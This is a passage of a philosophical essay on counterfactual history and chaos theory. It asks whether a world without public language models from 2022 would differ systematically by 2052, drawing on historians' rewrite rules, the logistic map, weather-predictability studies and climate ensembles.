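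### How much history may one rewrite?

Historians who use counterfactuals often follow the minimal rewrite rule, which is to change as little of history as possible. The rule goes back to a 1905 essay by the sociologist Max Weber, who reasoned that the more we disturb people's goals and circumstances, the less we can predict their behaviour. Lebow illustrates it with Ronald Reagan's part in ending the Cold War. To remove Reagan from the story, it is better to imagine that John Hinckley's bullet lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ than to invent a way for Reagan to lose the 1980 election.

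Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin restated the rule in 1996, and Virmajoki finds two requirements in their version. The starting change must be plausible given what we know of the period, and every later step must also fit what we know. The second requirement rules out the claim that the United States would have invaded Cuba in 1962 if the Soviet Union had not deployed missiles there, because American leaders had considered an invasion and rejected it on the grounds that the losses would be too great.

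Ferguson's stricter rule admits only alternatives that people at the time considered and that left a trace in the records. Lebow objects that this excludes accidents, which provide some of the most believable branch points. In Sarajevo, one conspirator had already failed to kill Franz Ferdinand when the archduke's car took a wrong turn and stopped in front of Gavrilo Princip. Nobody had considered that turn beforehand, but without it the archduke might easily have survived. People in the past were also poor judges of what was possible. Virmajoki points out that few people at the end of the nineteenth century expected fundamental changes in physics, which came soon afterwards.

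The no-AI question breaks the minimal rewrite rule. A delay of a few months at one company would be a small rewrite, but the question requires thirty years in which nobody releases a language model. Lebow calls such large rewrites "miracle" counterfactuals. One example is a Cold War without nuclear weapons, which would require rewriting a century of science and politics. He doesn't reject them, because to judge whether nuclear weapons did more good than harm, we have to compare the actual Cold War with one without them, however unlikely that is.

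Virmajoki would stipulate the change, as with the clouds over Eddington's eclipse. He thinks the hard part is tracking what happens afterwards, which requires generalizations that connect each stage to the next. Some of these are much easier to find than others. For example, to show that a scientific article would not have existed without the earlier one it comments on, we need only read the later article and assume that people who comment on a work were influenced by it.

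It is harder to show that the acceptance of an idea depended on scientists' ages. We would have to examine the physicist Max Planck's claim that new truths are accepted because their opponents die, and find out who was alive and what they thought. To trace twentieth-century physics without Einstein's theory and Eddington's observation, we would need to know which ideas were already circulating, how international science worked after the First World War, and how much observations affect whether scientists accept a theory.

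Tracking attitudes to obedience until 2052 would require generalizations about how children acquire values, how parents respond to prosperity and schooling, and how religions gain and lose members. What social scientists learned about these matters before late 2022 helps, because it all came from a world without the later chatbots. But historians would have to apply even good generalizations repeatedly, to circumstances less and less like those in which anyone tested them.

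### Mozart and the world wars

Lebow thinks we soon lose track of a counterfactual's consequences because long chains of events are improbable, events are interconnected, and later developments can undo the result. He illustrates the first problem with the deliberately far-fetched claim that neither world war nor the Holocaust would have occurred if Mozart had lived to sixty-five.

In this story, Mozart lives on and creates a new "postclassicist" style. Other composers, writers and artists imitate it, and romanticism becomes marginal. This has political effects, because Enlightenment ideas stay alive and nationalism remains weaker. The last of these five steps includes several others, such as reforms that hold Austria-Hungary together and a Germany content with its position.

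The probability of the whole chain is the product

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If each step has a chance of one half, five steps give 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Eight steps give about 0.004 (Lebow prints .003). As with the weeks without an upheaval, more reliable steps only delay the decline, and a longer horizon usually means more steps.

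Lebow's calculation is slightly too pessimistic as an answer to what would have happened if Mozart had lived. It counts Mozart's survival as one of the uncertain steps, but his survival is already a premise of the question. The chance that the other four steps all happen is about 6 per cent.

The product is also only the chance of one route, and an outcome may be reachable by many. If *r* is the chance that a particular story comes true, the chance of an outcome *C* is

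P(*C*) = *r* × P(*C* | the story comes true) + (1 − *r*) × P(*C* | it does not).

Suppose that, in a five-step story about a country without language models, a school reform leads by stages to a smaller share of parents naming obedience in 2052. The story has only a 3 per cent chance of being true. But suppose the share also falls in 80 per cent of the histories in which the story fails, because prosperity or the deaths of older generations bring it down anyway. The total chance of a fall is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.8, or about 81 per cent, even though the story is almost certainly false.

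Long chains therefore make detailed timelines improbable, but they don't show that every claim about a distant date is hopeless. Actual history was just as improbable beforehand. Nobody in 1791 could have given the true sequence of events up to 1914 more than a tiny chance. Lebow draws this distinction by asking researchers to say whether they mean one specific world, a set of worlds that share some characteristic, or any world other than ours. A claim about the exact share of adults in 2052 is close to the first kind, and a claim about a downward trend is the second kind.

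### Changes that spread and changes that fade

A different problem is that events are interconnected, so we can't change one part of the past and keep the rest. Lebow considers the claim that Richard Nixon, had he won the very close election of 1960, would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba instead of imposing a blockade. The claim is plausible because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, but the same hawkishness might also have led him to send American forces to support the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If that had brought down Fidel Castro, the Soviet Union would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to a year later, and there would have been no missile crisis.

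Nixon would also have appointed a different secretary of defense, who would have chosen different commanders, and their choices would have affected promotions further down. Lebow notes that the behaviour of individual officers mattered in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. He compares history to a spring mattress, in which cutting one spring shifts the position and tension of the others.

The political scientist James Fearon drew another comparison, with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each of which updates at every step by a fixed rule based on its own state and its neighbours'. In a row where each cell responds only to itself and the cells beside it, altering one cell can affect at most three cells after one step, five after two and 61 after thirty. The actual effect depends on the rule. If each cell adopts the majority state among itself and its two neighbours,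 a uniform row with one altered cell becomes uniform again at the next step. If each cell instead turns black when one neighbour was black and the other white, and white otherwise, the alteration keeps spreading outwards forever.

Even someone who knows all the rules of a cellular automaton may have no shortcut for working out the state of a distant cell, and historians don't know history's rules. Fearon recommends considering only causes that are close to their supposed effects in time and, in some sense, in space. He would also consider only changes likely to produce the intended result and few other effects.

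Lebow finds this far too restrictive, because almost any change large enough to test a theory has many effects. He cites the political scientist Steven Weber, who argues that if we knew enough to recognize a change with minimal effects, we would no longer need the counterfactual.

Fearon also suggests that where we can't show what would have happened without some cause, we may still be able to show that the actual outcome would not have happened. Over thirty years, this is too easy to show for an outcome as precise as the exact share of adults naming obedience, since a stray air molecule would also have changed it. To tell us anything about AI, the argument has to concern an outcome broad enough that such accidents would not have changed it.

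Some outcomes survive very large changes. Lebow makes this point when he warns about "second-order counterfactuals", later developments that may return history to its old course. His example is the Spanish Armada, the fleet that Philip II sent against England in 1588. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think the invasion might well have succeeded with better communication, different decisions by local commanders or better weather, and that a Spanish army that got ashore would almost certainly have conquered the country. But Philip III, a much less capable ruler, would have inherited an overextended empire, and they believe England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon.

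Lebow suspects that many changes, perhaps most, lose their effect over time in this way. If so, a longer horizon doesn't always mean a wider cross-world spread. On Martin and Parker's account, the worlds with and without a Spanish landing differ greatly in who rules England in 1590, but much less some decades later.

However, some effects of a change can last after others fade. Lebow also reports Parker's suggestion that the Armada's defeat opened North America to colonists from northern Europe and so made the United States possible. Sunstein describes another of Parker's scenarios, in which a successful landing restores Catholicism in England and eventually brings North America under Spanish rule. Even a brief occupation of England might therefore have determined who settled North America.

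The same historian found both a fading and a lasting effect of the same event, which makes it hard to trust either as a prediction. In *Altered Pasts*, a review of Evans's book, Robert Gellately (2014) raises a similar possibility about a German victory in the First World War. Such a victory might have prevented Hitler and the Second World War, yet Europe today might look much as it does, with Germany as the dominant economic and political power.

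Many what-if stories ignore such interruptions. The historian James Banner, in the Washington Examiner's *Past as Prologue* (2015), follows a chain in which two British generals join forces at Saratoga, New York falls, the navy moves south and the American Revolution fails. A hurricane off the coast could have stopped this sequence. Banner adds that counterfactual histories are usually essay-length because readers stop believing longer ones.

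### Estimating one quantity

Even Evans respects Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), though its counterfactual involves a far larger change than a wrong turn in Sarajevo. Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in the nineteenth century without railways. His study centres on a "social saving", the difference between the actual cost of shipping goods in 1890 and the cost of shipping the same goods between the same places by water and wagon, rather than on a narrative of how Americans would have lived. He found that the railways' contribution to the economy had been modest.

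Fogel held the shipments fixed, although without railways farms and towns would have been in other places and people would have shipped other goods. He could still tell that this assumption tends to exaggerate the loss, because businesses without railways would have adapted by moving closer to canals and rivers. Since he found only a small loss even with this exaggeration, his estimate supports the conclusion that the loss was small.

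Evans says that Fogel isn't really asking a "what-if" question, because the study measures the actual contribution of railways and offers no alternative timeline. Virmajoki and Sunstein both reject this distinction. A claim about what railways contributed is a claim about how the economy would have done without them. Fogel differs from Ferguson in the level of detail he needed. He wanted one total, to which millions of shipments contributed, and didn't need to know who would have been president or which firms would have prospered.

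Fogel's study still shows how hard it is to remove a technology from history. Part of his argument, in Lebow's summary, was that without railways there would have been a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to invent cars would almost certainly have been able to build railways. The assumption that made the loss of railways look small had undermined the premise that there were none. Anyone who imagines a history without language models but puts some other clever software in their place would risk the same mistake.

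The historian Jay Winter used a similar approach to estimate how many British men of each age the First World War killed. Winter used life insurance records and the trend of the previous decade to project what death rates would have been from 1914 to 1918 without the war, and compared these with the actual rates for each five-year age group. This assumes that the old trend would have continued, which is fairly safe for peacetime mortality over four years, but it doesn't require any story about who would have lived or what they would have done.

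A study of the no-AI question that followed this approach would try to estimate the systematic effect of language models on the share of adults who name obedience. It would not describe the country of 2052, so it would not depend on a detailed and therefore improbable timeline. But Fogel could rely on transport prices and well-developed economic theory, and Winter on mortality tables. Nobody has an equally reliable account of what changes a nation's views on raising children, and a trend in those views may not last thirty years even if nothing unusual happens.

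### Evidence and imagination

Helen Zhao discusses three worries about counterfactuals in *Counterfactual History* (2023). The first is that counterfactual events leave no documents. The second is that changing one event might unpredictably change others, so generalizations drawn from actual history give only weak support to claims about the altered one. The third is wishful thinking. Zhao replies that the standards we use to judge knowledge also regulate how people construct counterfactual narratives, and she defends such history as legitimate.

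That reply is most convincing near the branch point. Lebow describes how historians could investigate what the Soviet Union would have done if someone other than Gorbachev had taken over in 1985. The other contenders had careers and known preferences, and historians can study the political situation any of them would have faced. Historians infer the motives of real people in a similar way, often also without direct evidence.

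By 2015, however, the actual archives would contain nothing about what the leaders in such a history were planning. Virmajoki, citing Zhao, notes that we may be able to track individual counterfactual statements but that whole narratives are much harder to track. Wishful thinking also becomes easier as evidence grows scarcer. Someone who dislikes chatbots, for example, can easily imagine a 2052 without them in which parents hold all the values that person approves of.

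When evidence runs short, people fall back on what they can imagine. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how this affects experts on world politics. Lebow's article describes one of their experiments, in which three groups of foreign-policy experts judged how inevitable the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis had been. The first group received no extra material, the second read about three junctures at which the crisis might have turned out differently, and the third also read three arguments for the plausibility of each juncture. The more detail the experts received, the more contingent they judged the outcome to be.

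In another experiment, Tetlock and Lebow asked experts when some peaceful resolution of the crisis had become inevitable, and when all the more violent alternatives had become impossible. Logically, these are the same moment. Yet the experts saw substantially more contingency when they thought about the violent alternatives, even though the two questions were almost next to each other in the questionnaire.

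Imagining alternatives can reduce hindsight bias, but it can also make experts' probabilities inconsistent. Tetlock and Lebow found that many experts could surprise themselves by imagining how history might have gone, while those most committed to general laws of politics were more likely to dismiss the idea that it had nearly gone otherwise. The more effort experts put into exploring alternative worlds, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. Somebody might give a 40 per cent chance to each of three mutually exclusive outcomes, for a total of 120 per cent. Researchers can use the experiments to detect such inconsistencies, but not to measure how contingent the missile crisis was.

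Tetlock and Lebow recommend balancing the intuitions that the two kinds of question produce. For the no-AI question, this would mean asking some experts when a fall in the share naming obedience became inevitable and others when a rise became impossible. If the two groups' answers were far apart, much of the cross-world spread they reported would come from the wording. Experts asked only for vivid stories about 2052 would probably report a wider spread, and those asked only about the forces behind the trend would report a narrower one.

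## Does chaos make long-range counterfactuals indeterminate?

Ferguson borrowed the word "chaotic" from mathematics, where it means something narrower than "disordered". A chaotic system follows exact rules, but two copies that start in slightly different states soon have no more in common than two states picked at random. The weather is the best-studied example. Historians and philosophers disagree about whether human history is another.

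### Errors that double

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), chaotic systems are deterministic, nonlinear, aperiodic and sensitive to their initial conditions. Deterministic means that each state has only one possible future. In a nonlinear system effects need not be proportional to causes, and an aperiodic one never settles into a repeating cycle. Sensitivity has an exact form. For almost any two states that start a tiny distance *d*₀ apart, the distance after time *t* is about

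*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ exp(*kt*).

Here *k* is a positive number, the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast differences grow. Solving for *t* gives the time that an error of size *d*₀ takes to reach size *D*:

*t* = (1/*k*) ln(*D*/*d*₀).

Chaos requires more than exponential growth of differences. If a rule multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step, the gap between two starting numbers grows exponentially, but both numbers keep rising and the larger one stays ahead. A chaotic system also stays within a limited range. It stretches small differences and then folds them back, as a baker kneads dough, so that neighbouring states soon end up in unrelated places.

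The logistic map, a rule that can serve as a crude model of an animal population, does this with very little machinery. It turns a number *x* between 0 and 1 into the next number by the formula

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₜ (1 − *x*ₜ).

With *r* = 4 the map is chaotic and *k* is ln 2, so errors double at each step on average. The table follows two starting numbers that differ by a thousandth.

| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 | Gap |
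|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

The gap doesn't double at every step, and it shrinks between steps 2 and 3. But ten doublings turn a thousandth into about one, the whole range of the map, and by step 10 the two sequences are unrelated. By the same formula, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to fill the range in about 33 steps and an error of 10⁻²⁰ in about 66, so measuring the start ten billion times more precisely only doubles the number of steps we can predict.

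Still, the formula sets no final limit on prediction, because ten more decimal places give another 33 steps. If weather worked like this, a sufficiently exact description of the air in November 2022 would in principle allow a forecast for any later date.

### A horizon that precision cannot extend

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found in 1963 that a simple model of a heated fluid was sensitive to small differences in its starting state. In 1969 he proposed that prediction is even more limited in fluids with many scales of motion. Two nearly identical states of such a fluid, he argued, become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a finite time, and reducing the initial error cannot lengthen that time. Lorenz called such systems "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems", although deterministic laws govern them.

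Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that the exponential formula holds only while the error is smaller than the smallest motions in the fluid. A turbulent fluid contains eddies of very different sizes. The time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to its size raised to the power 2/3, so an eddy an eighth as wide turns over in a quarter of the time. For a wind of ten metres per second and eddies up to a kilometre across, their formulas give turnover times of about 100 seconds for the largest eddies and 0.003 seconds for the smallest. At the smallest scale, cutting the initial error to a tenth would delay its growth by roughly 0.007 seconds.

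A simplified calculation shows how this produces a fixed horizon. Suppose an error needs one turnover time to spread from eddies of a given size to eddies twice as large. Each stage then takes about 0.63 times as long as the stage after it. If the largest eddies turn over in time *T*, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies takes over the whole fluid after

*T* (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = *T*/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 *T*.

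If *T* were five days, an invented figure, the total would be about thirteen and a half days. Confining the initial error to eddies a millionth as wide as the largest, rather than a thousandth, would add two hours. Shrinking the error any further, no matter how far, would add only about another minute.

A real butterfly disturbs the air only at the smallest scales, and Valadão and colleagues point out that such a disturbance may shrink before it grows. But the random motion of molecules also constantly disturbs the air at those scales, which limits how far the disturbance can shrink.

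### How many days of weather?

The familiar two-week limit on weather prediction is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, so it is more useful as an illustration of the argument than as an estimate of the limit. Later estimates, most of which Vonich and Hakim review, are somewhat longer.

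| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Early model in which errors double every five days | About 2 weeks |
| Present forecasts with a tenth of the initial error, middle latitudes | About 15 days |
| Nearly identical runs of a detailed physical model | 17 days in middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Averages over many forecasts | About 23 days |
| Machine-learned model with starting states tuned in hindsight | 27.5 days of useful skill, detectable skill to 33 |

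The last row shows Vonich and Hakim's own result. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that learned to predict weather from decades of data. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that actually followed. This cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. For 61 of those starting times, they calculated with more decimal places and tuned the forecasts over 32 days, which produced the figures in the table.

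Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim take the forecasts as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for at least this long at large scales. But an adjusted starting state may also compensate for GraphCast's own faults. When they gave the adjusted states to another network, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

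In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states alone and tuned GraphCast to each stretch of weather instead. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting states had, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the original error lay in the starting state or the model. The researchers also tried keeping changes to the starting state only when those changes improved both networks' forecasts. The gap between the two networks' improvements then fell from 64 per cent to 10 per cent, so these changes may be closer to real corrections.

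Machine-learned weather models also provide poor evidence on this question. GraphCast is chaotic, but errors in it double about once a day however small they are, as in the logistic map. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of faster growth in smaller errors to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simple system of equations, also due to Lorenz, with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them much better than a network trained on complete data, but errors in it grew about eight times too slowly. The network trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth.

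Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by different intervals. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and lacked the butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, smaller errors grew faster, somewhat as Lorenz predicted, and forecasts were useful for only two days. But the one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can introduce new errors, so the simple equations provide clearer evidence. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) cites a comparison of three ways of disturbing Pangu-Weather's starting states, all of which made the forecasts look more certain than they were.

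Who is right hardly matters over a horizon of thirty years. Even if errors in the real atmosphere grew only at GraphCast's steady rate of one doubling a day, a disturbance would grow in 146 days by a factor of 10⁴⁴, roughly the number of molecules in the atmosphere. At that rate, the daily weather in a world without ChatGPT would have lost all resemblance to ours by the summer of 2023.

### One outcome for each exact start

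Chaos therefore doesn't make the future of an exact state indeterminate. In a deterministic world, the indeterminacy comes from the counterfactual's antecedent, because no sentence anyone could write specifies one exact arrangement of molecules.

Suppose someone asks what the sixtieth number in a logistic map sequence would have been if the sequence had started at 0.3, correct to ten decimal places. Infinitely many exact starting values fit that description, and each leads to one particular sixtieth number. But after about 33 steps these sequences have spread over the whole range, so the question has no determinate answer. Specifying another decimal place delays this spread by only about three steps.

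A description to ten decimal places is precise for almost any purpose, and it is far more precise than "No large language model was released to the public from late 2022 on" or any other intervention a historian could stipulate. In fluids of Lorenz's kind, extra precision also brings smaller and smaller gains. Yet in the logistic map, almost all the starting numbers produce long sequences in which about 20.5 per cent of the values lie above 0.9. Similarly, if one follows a large sample of the starting numbers to step 60, about 20.5 per cent of the values at that step will be above 0.9. "The sixtieth number would have been above 0.9" has no determinate truth value on Stalnaker's theory and is false on David Lewis's, but "there would have been about a 20 per cent chance of it" is plausibly true.

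Chaos even helps with the problem of how to weight the candidate worlds, because in a strongly chaotic system the weights hardly matter. Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation* describes a method that goes back to the mathematician Henri Poincaré. The starting states that lead to a given outcome are so finely interspersed with the others that any reasonably smooth weighting gives nearly the same answer. Only a weighting designed to pick out particular starting states would give a different one.

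Such statistics depend on the rule, however. If *r* is 3.2 instead of 4, almost every starting number leads to a sequence that alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80, and no value stays above 0.9. Changing the starting number is like incidental divergence, since it alters the individual values but not the long-run pattern. Changing the rule alters the pattern itself, as a systematic effect would.

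### Thirty versions of one century

Climate scientists separate the two by running the same model many times. In 2015 Jennifer Kay and colleagues presented the Community Earth System Model Large Ensemble, thirty simulations of the Earth's climate from 1920 to 2100. They gave every run the same greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences, with high emissions in the twenty-first century. The runs differed at the start only in air temperature, by less than a trillionth of a degree.

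Each run soon had its own weather, and El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, came in different years. Some runs contained decades in which global warming almost paused. Even over three decades, a region's winters could warm strongly in one run and cool slightly in another. But in all thirty runs the world became much warmer by 2100, and by similar amounts. Questions about the global trend over the century therefore have the same answer in every run, unlike questions about a particular winter.

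The average over such runs estimates *m*₁, the average over worlds that share a cause and differ only by accident. To see what the climate would do without the cause, Kay and colleagues also ran the model for more than a thousand years under preindustrial conditions. Comparing that run with the average of the thirty shows the systematic effect of greenhouse gases and other outside influences, and the scatter among the thirty shows how far accidents can move any one history from the average.

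These simulations also show that a longer horizon can make some questions more determinate, provided that the cause keeps acting in one direction and accidents do not add up as fast. Over ten years, accidents can hide the warming, and the runs may disagree even about the direction of the temperature change. Over a hundred years, the gases have so much more influence than the accidents that all the runs agree on the direction. If language models steadily pushed parents away from obedience, the direction of their effect might also be clearer in 2052 than in 2027, though the exact share would be less clear.

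The climate runs can establish only so much, because all thirty share the same equations and therefore any errors in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "faithful model assumption" for the assumption that a model's possible states correspond to those of the real system. Physicists have good reasons to trust much of a climate model because it rests on well-tested laws of motion and heat, but nobody has equally well-tested equations for attitudes to child-rearing.

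### The butterfly changes the outcome but not the odds

In a 1972 talk, Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He added that if a flap could help produce a tornado, it could equally well help prevent one. Park builds on this remark to argue that the tornado may depend on the flap even though the flap makes it no more likely.

Suppose that a butterfly flapped and that a tornado struck a certain Texan town a month later. Park holds the rest of the atmosphere exactly as it was and considers all the precise ways in which the butterfly could have flapped, or could have stayed still. Some precise flaps lead to the tornado and others don't. The same is true of the precise ways of staying still. Park pictures two cookies with tiny sprinkles scattered evenly through both, where the sprinkles are the states that lead to a tornado. They take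 up the same small proportion of each cookie, so

P(tornado | flap and exact background) ≈ P(tornado | no flap and exact background).

Whether or not the butterfly flaps, the probability of a tornado in that town at that time is close to the ordinary one, which is tiny. So if the butterfly had not flapped, the tornado would very probably not have occurred. The two cases differ because we know that the actual flap was one of the rare ones that led to a tornado, and we can't assume a similarly rare outcome if the butterfly had stayed still. As Park puts it, changing almost anything in the distant past amounts to rolling the dice again.

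Other events can be irrelevant in a more ordinary way. If somebody in London sneezes a moment before the tornado touches down in Texas, the tornado's probability is unchanged because it would have come whatever the details of the sneeze. A sneeze a month earlier would also leave the probability unchanged, but its details might have decided whether the tornado came, so probabilities alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

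Whether the flap caused the tornado depends on one's theory of causation. It did if a cause is something without which the effect would very probably not have happened, but not if a cause must raise the probability of its effect. Park concludes that the ordinary concept of a cause does not determinately apply here. That seems reasonable, and it suggests that we can avoid confusion about AI by saying which relation we mean.

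Like the tornado, any exact share of adults naming obedience in 2052 is improbable beforehand. The share would therefore very probably have been different without language models, but it would also very probably have been different if a single air molecule had moved. To show that releasing the models had a systematic effect, one has to show that it changed the probabilities, for example by making a share below 35 per cent more likely.

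Unlike tornadoes, coarse outcomes can be likely to occur even if the past were slightly different. Park's example is sunshine in a patch of the Mojave Desert. Some alterations to the distant past would lead to clouds there today, but sunshine is so common that it would probably occur in most of the alternatives. If a decline in obedience by 2052 is as probable as sunshine in the Mojave, then it would very probably have happened without the stray molecule, and "the share would have fallen" is approximately true in Hájek's sense.

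Park's argument also has a disturbing implication if it is applied to society without restriction. It relies on mixing, which means that an initial range of states eventually spreads evenly through all the states the system can reach, like a drop of ink in a glass of water. In a fully mixed system, no event we can describe in ordinary terms has a lasting effect on the probabilities. If thirty years were enough for society to mix, an event confined to 2022 would have no systematic effect on values by 2052, however important it was at first.

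Society does not seem to mix that fast. Portuguese ships reached Brazil in 1500, which still makes a Brazilian today far more likely to speak Portuguese. Laws, scriptures and school systems can also preserve an event's influence for centuries. The no-AI question also removes language models for the whole thirty years, rather than changing a single event like a wing flap. This is closer to changing *r* in the logistic map, or the greenhouse gases in a climate model, than to changing the starting number. Both points leave room for a systematic effect in 2052, but neither establishes its size.

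### Is history chaotic?

The debate among historians began with two articles in the journal *History and Theory*. George Reisch's *Chaos, History, and Narrative* (1991) responded to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who held that historians explain an event by deriving it from earlier conditions and general laws. Reisch argued that any laws of history would be nonlinear and the course of history chaotic. Deriving an event from conditions long before it would therefore require knowing those conditions exactly, which is generally impossible. Historians can work with less exact knowledge if they divide the period into short scenes and explain each from the one before. Reisch concluded that good explanations over long periods must be narratives.

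In *History, Differential Equations, and the Problem of Narration* (1991), the economist Deirdre McCloskey compared a historian's story with an engineer's differential equation, since both organize events in time. In chaotic equations, large results need not have large causes. McCloskey thought the same was true of history, and that engineers and historians therefore struggle to explain or predict, because they rarely know the initial conditions in enough detail.

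Reisch's remedy of splitting a history into scenes works better for actual history than for imagined history. A historian of real events can consult the records at the start of each scene and correct any accumulated error, much as forecasters feed new observations into their models every day. An imagined history has no records after the branch point, so the historian has to begin the second scene from a guess about how the first one ended. Splitting it into scenes therefore doesn't stop the errors from growing.

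Roth and Ryckman (1995), in *Chaos, Clio, and Scientific Illusions of Understanding*, rejected the comparison between chaos theory and history. They thought that chaos theory can't model historical events, and so can't explain them, and that the analogy doesn't bring history closer to the sciences either. Terms such as "sensitive dependence" have an exact meaning inside a mathematical theory, and a historian who borrows them without the mathematics has at best a very loose guide to thinking, which is easy to mistake for an explanation.

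They have found a real gap. Calling a system chaotic in the strict sense requires variables that describe its state, a rule that turns one state into the next, and a measure of the distance between states. Historians have supplied none of these for a society. "For want of a nail the kingdom was lost" may be true, but one case of a small cause having a large effect doesn't establish that small differences grow exponentially, or that they do so for almost every starting state. One grain can make a pile of sand collapse even though thousands of earlier grains made no difference.

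Reisch defended the comparison in *Scientism Without Tears* (1995). He argued that if Roth and Ryckman were right, historians would also have to give up explanations that borrow concepts from linear science. More usefully, he suggested that complexity may be local in historical time and space, so that some periods and places would be very sensitive to small events while others would not. He illustrated this suggestion with an episode from the history of science.

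This would make it impossible to state one horizon for all of history. In a given country, small accidents might cancel out for twenty-five years, and then a few votes in a constitutional crisis might decide what every school teaches. Whether the share naming obedience in 2052 is nearly determinate would depend on whether such a moment occurs between 2022 and 2052, which may itself differ between candidate worlds.

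In the same issue, Michael Shermer's *Exorcising Laplace's Demon* (1995) defended a chaotic model of historical sequences, with a worked historical example. The project did not become a research programme. In *Chaos i historia*, Gablankowski (2006) judged that attempts to integrate chaos theory and history had produced no results and that the proposed methods could not have worked in practice. He still hoped that historians could use the theory to analyse causal relations.

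The psychologist Trevor Harley (2014), in *History lessons*, contrasts an "inertial" past, which soon returns to its course after a disturbance, with a chaotic one, in which small events lead to a completely different course. He thinks the real past is a blend of the two. He pictures it as a landscape of hills and valleys in which events roll downhill. The valley bottoms are "historical attractors", outcomes that many starting points lead to. The landscape also keeps changing, sometimes slowly and sometimes violently.

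Harley's main example is the First World War. He thinks it would probably have broken out even if Franz Ferdinand had survived, because the arms race, ethnic tensions and poor diplomatic channels meant that many different chains of events would have led to a European war. Fewer would have led to a war in which Britain stayed neutral. If Europe had avoided war in 1914, conditions a few years later might have favored a different outcome, such as a Russian attack on Germany.

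He finds some support in a simulation by the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett, who calculated which alliances in the Second World War would have been most stable. The most stable arrangement was very close to the real one, except that it put Poland on Germany's side. Another, nearly as stable, set the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Greece against everyone else. If the calculation is right, few outcomes were likely, but accidents could still have determined which of two very different wars took place.

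The valleys help us picture how the candidate worlds could agree on a coarse outcome but disagree on details. As a theory, however, they explain too little. In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system's trajectories converge on. Chaotic systems can have attractors too, so finding one doesn't show that outcomes are predictable. And because Harley allows the landscape to change unpredictably, one can fit a valley to any event after it has happened. He concedes that the choice of variables is arbitrary and that no experiment can decide between the inertial and chaotic views, because nobody can rerun the past. He concludes that historians are ultimately telling stories.

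### What nobody has measured

Whether society itself is chaotic matters less than it seems, because histories can diverge either way. The weather is chaotic and keeps disturbing what people do, so even a society that damped every disturbance would receive new ones each day. The no-AI question depends on whether the effects of these disturbances on something as coarse as a national percentage die out, persist or grow.

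Answering this question would require three quantities that meteorologists have for the atmosphere. The first is the rate *k* at which two nearly identical societies drift apart, measured separately for small and large differences because Lorenz's argument shows that the rates can be very unequal. The second is how far apart the societies end up once the drift stops. Rapid divergence would matter little if two versions of a country never differed by more than three points in the share naming obedience, but even slow divergence could matter a great deal if the limit were forty points. The third is how long a society retains the influence of its starting state, because a systematic effect can outlast its cause only for that long.

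Nobody has measured any of these for a nation's values, and the available data are very sparse. GraphCast was trained on about 54,000 successive states of the atmosphere, recorded every six hours over 37 years. The World Values Survey has included questions about children's qualities in fewer than ten rounds since 1981. A survey of a thousand people also has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it can't detect a small difference until most of the growth is over. Even with frequent data, it is hard to tell a chaotic process from one with random shocks when there is a record of only one history.

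A computer model of society could not easily show how fast small differences grow in real societies. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' experiments show that a model can forecast large-scale behaviour well because its training data leave out the small motions, and that errors in such a model grow far too slowly. A model of social change trained only on national percentages would likewise leave out individual meetings, illnesses and elections. Its simulated histories might stay close together for thirty years even if the histories of real countries would diverge.

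## How soon does a small change alter who is born and who leads?

We can estimate how fast two copies of a society would come to contain different people, though nobody has measured how fast their opinions would diverge.

### From the weather to conception

If a single air molecule had been out of place on 30 November 2022, the weather would have been different all over the world by the summer of 2023, and people would have gone about their days at slightly different times. We can see from everyday life that weather alters people's timing. We don't know how many people's schedules a given change in the weather affects, but delays of a few minutes are very common.

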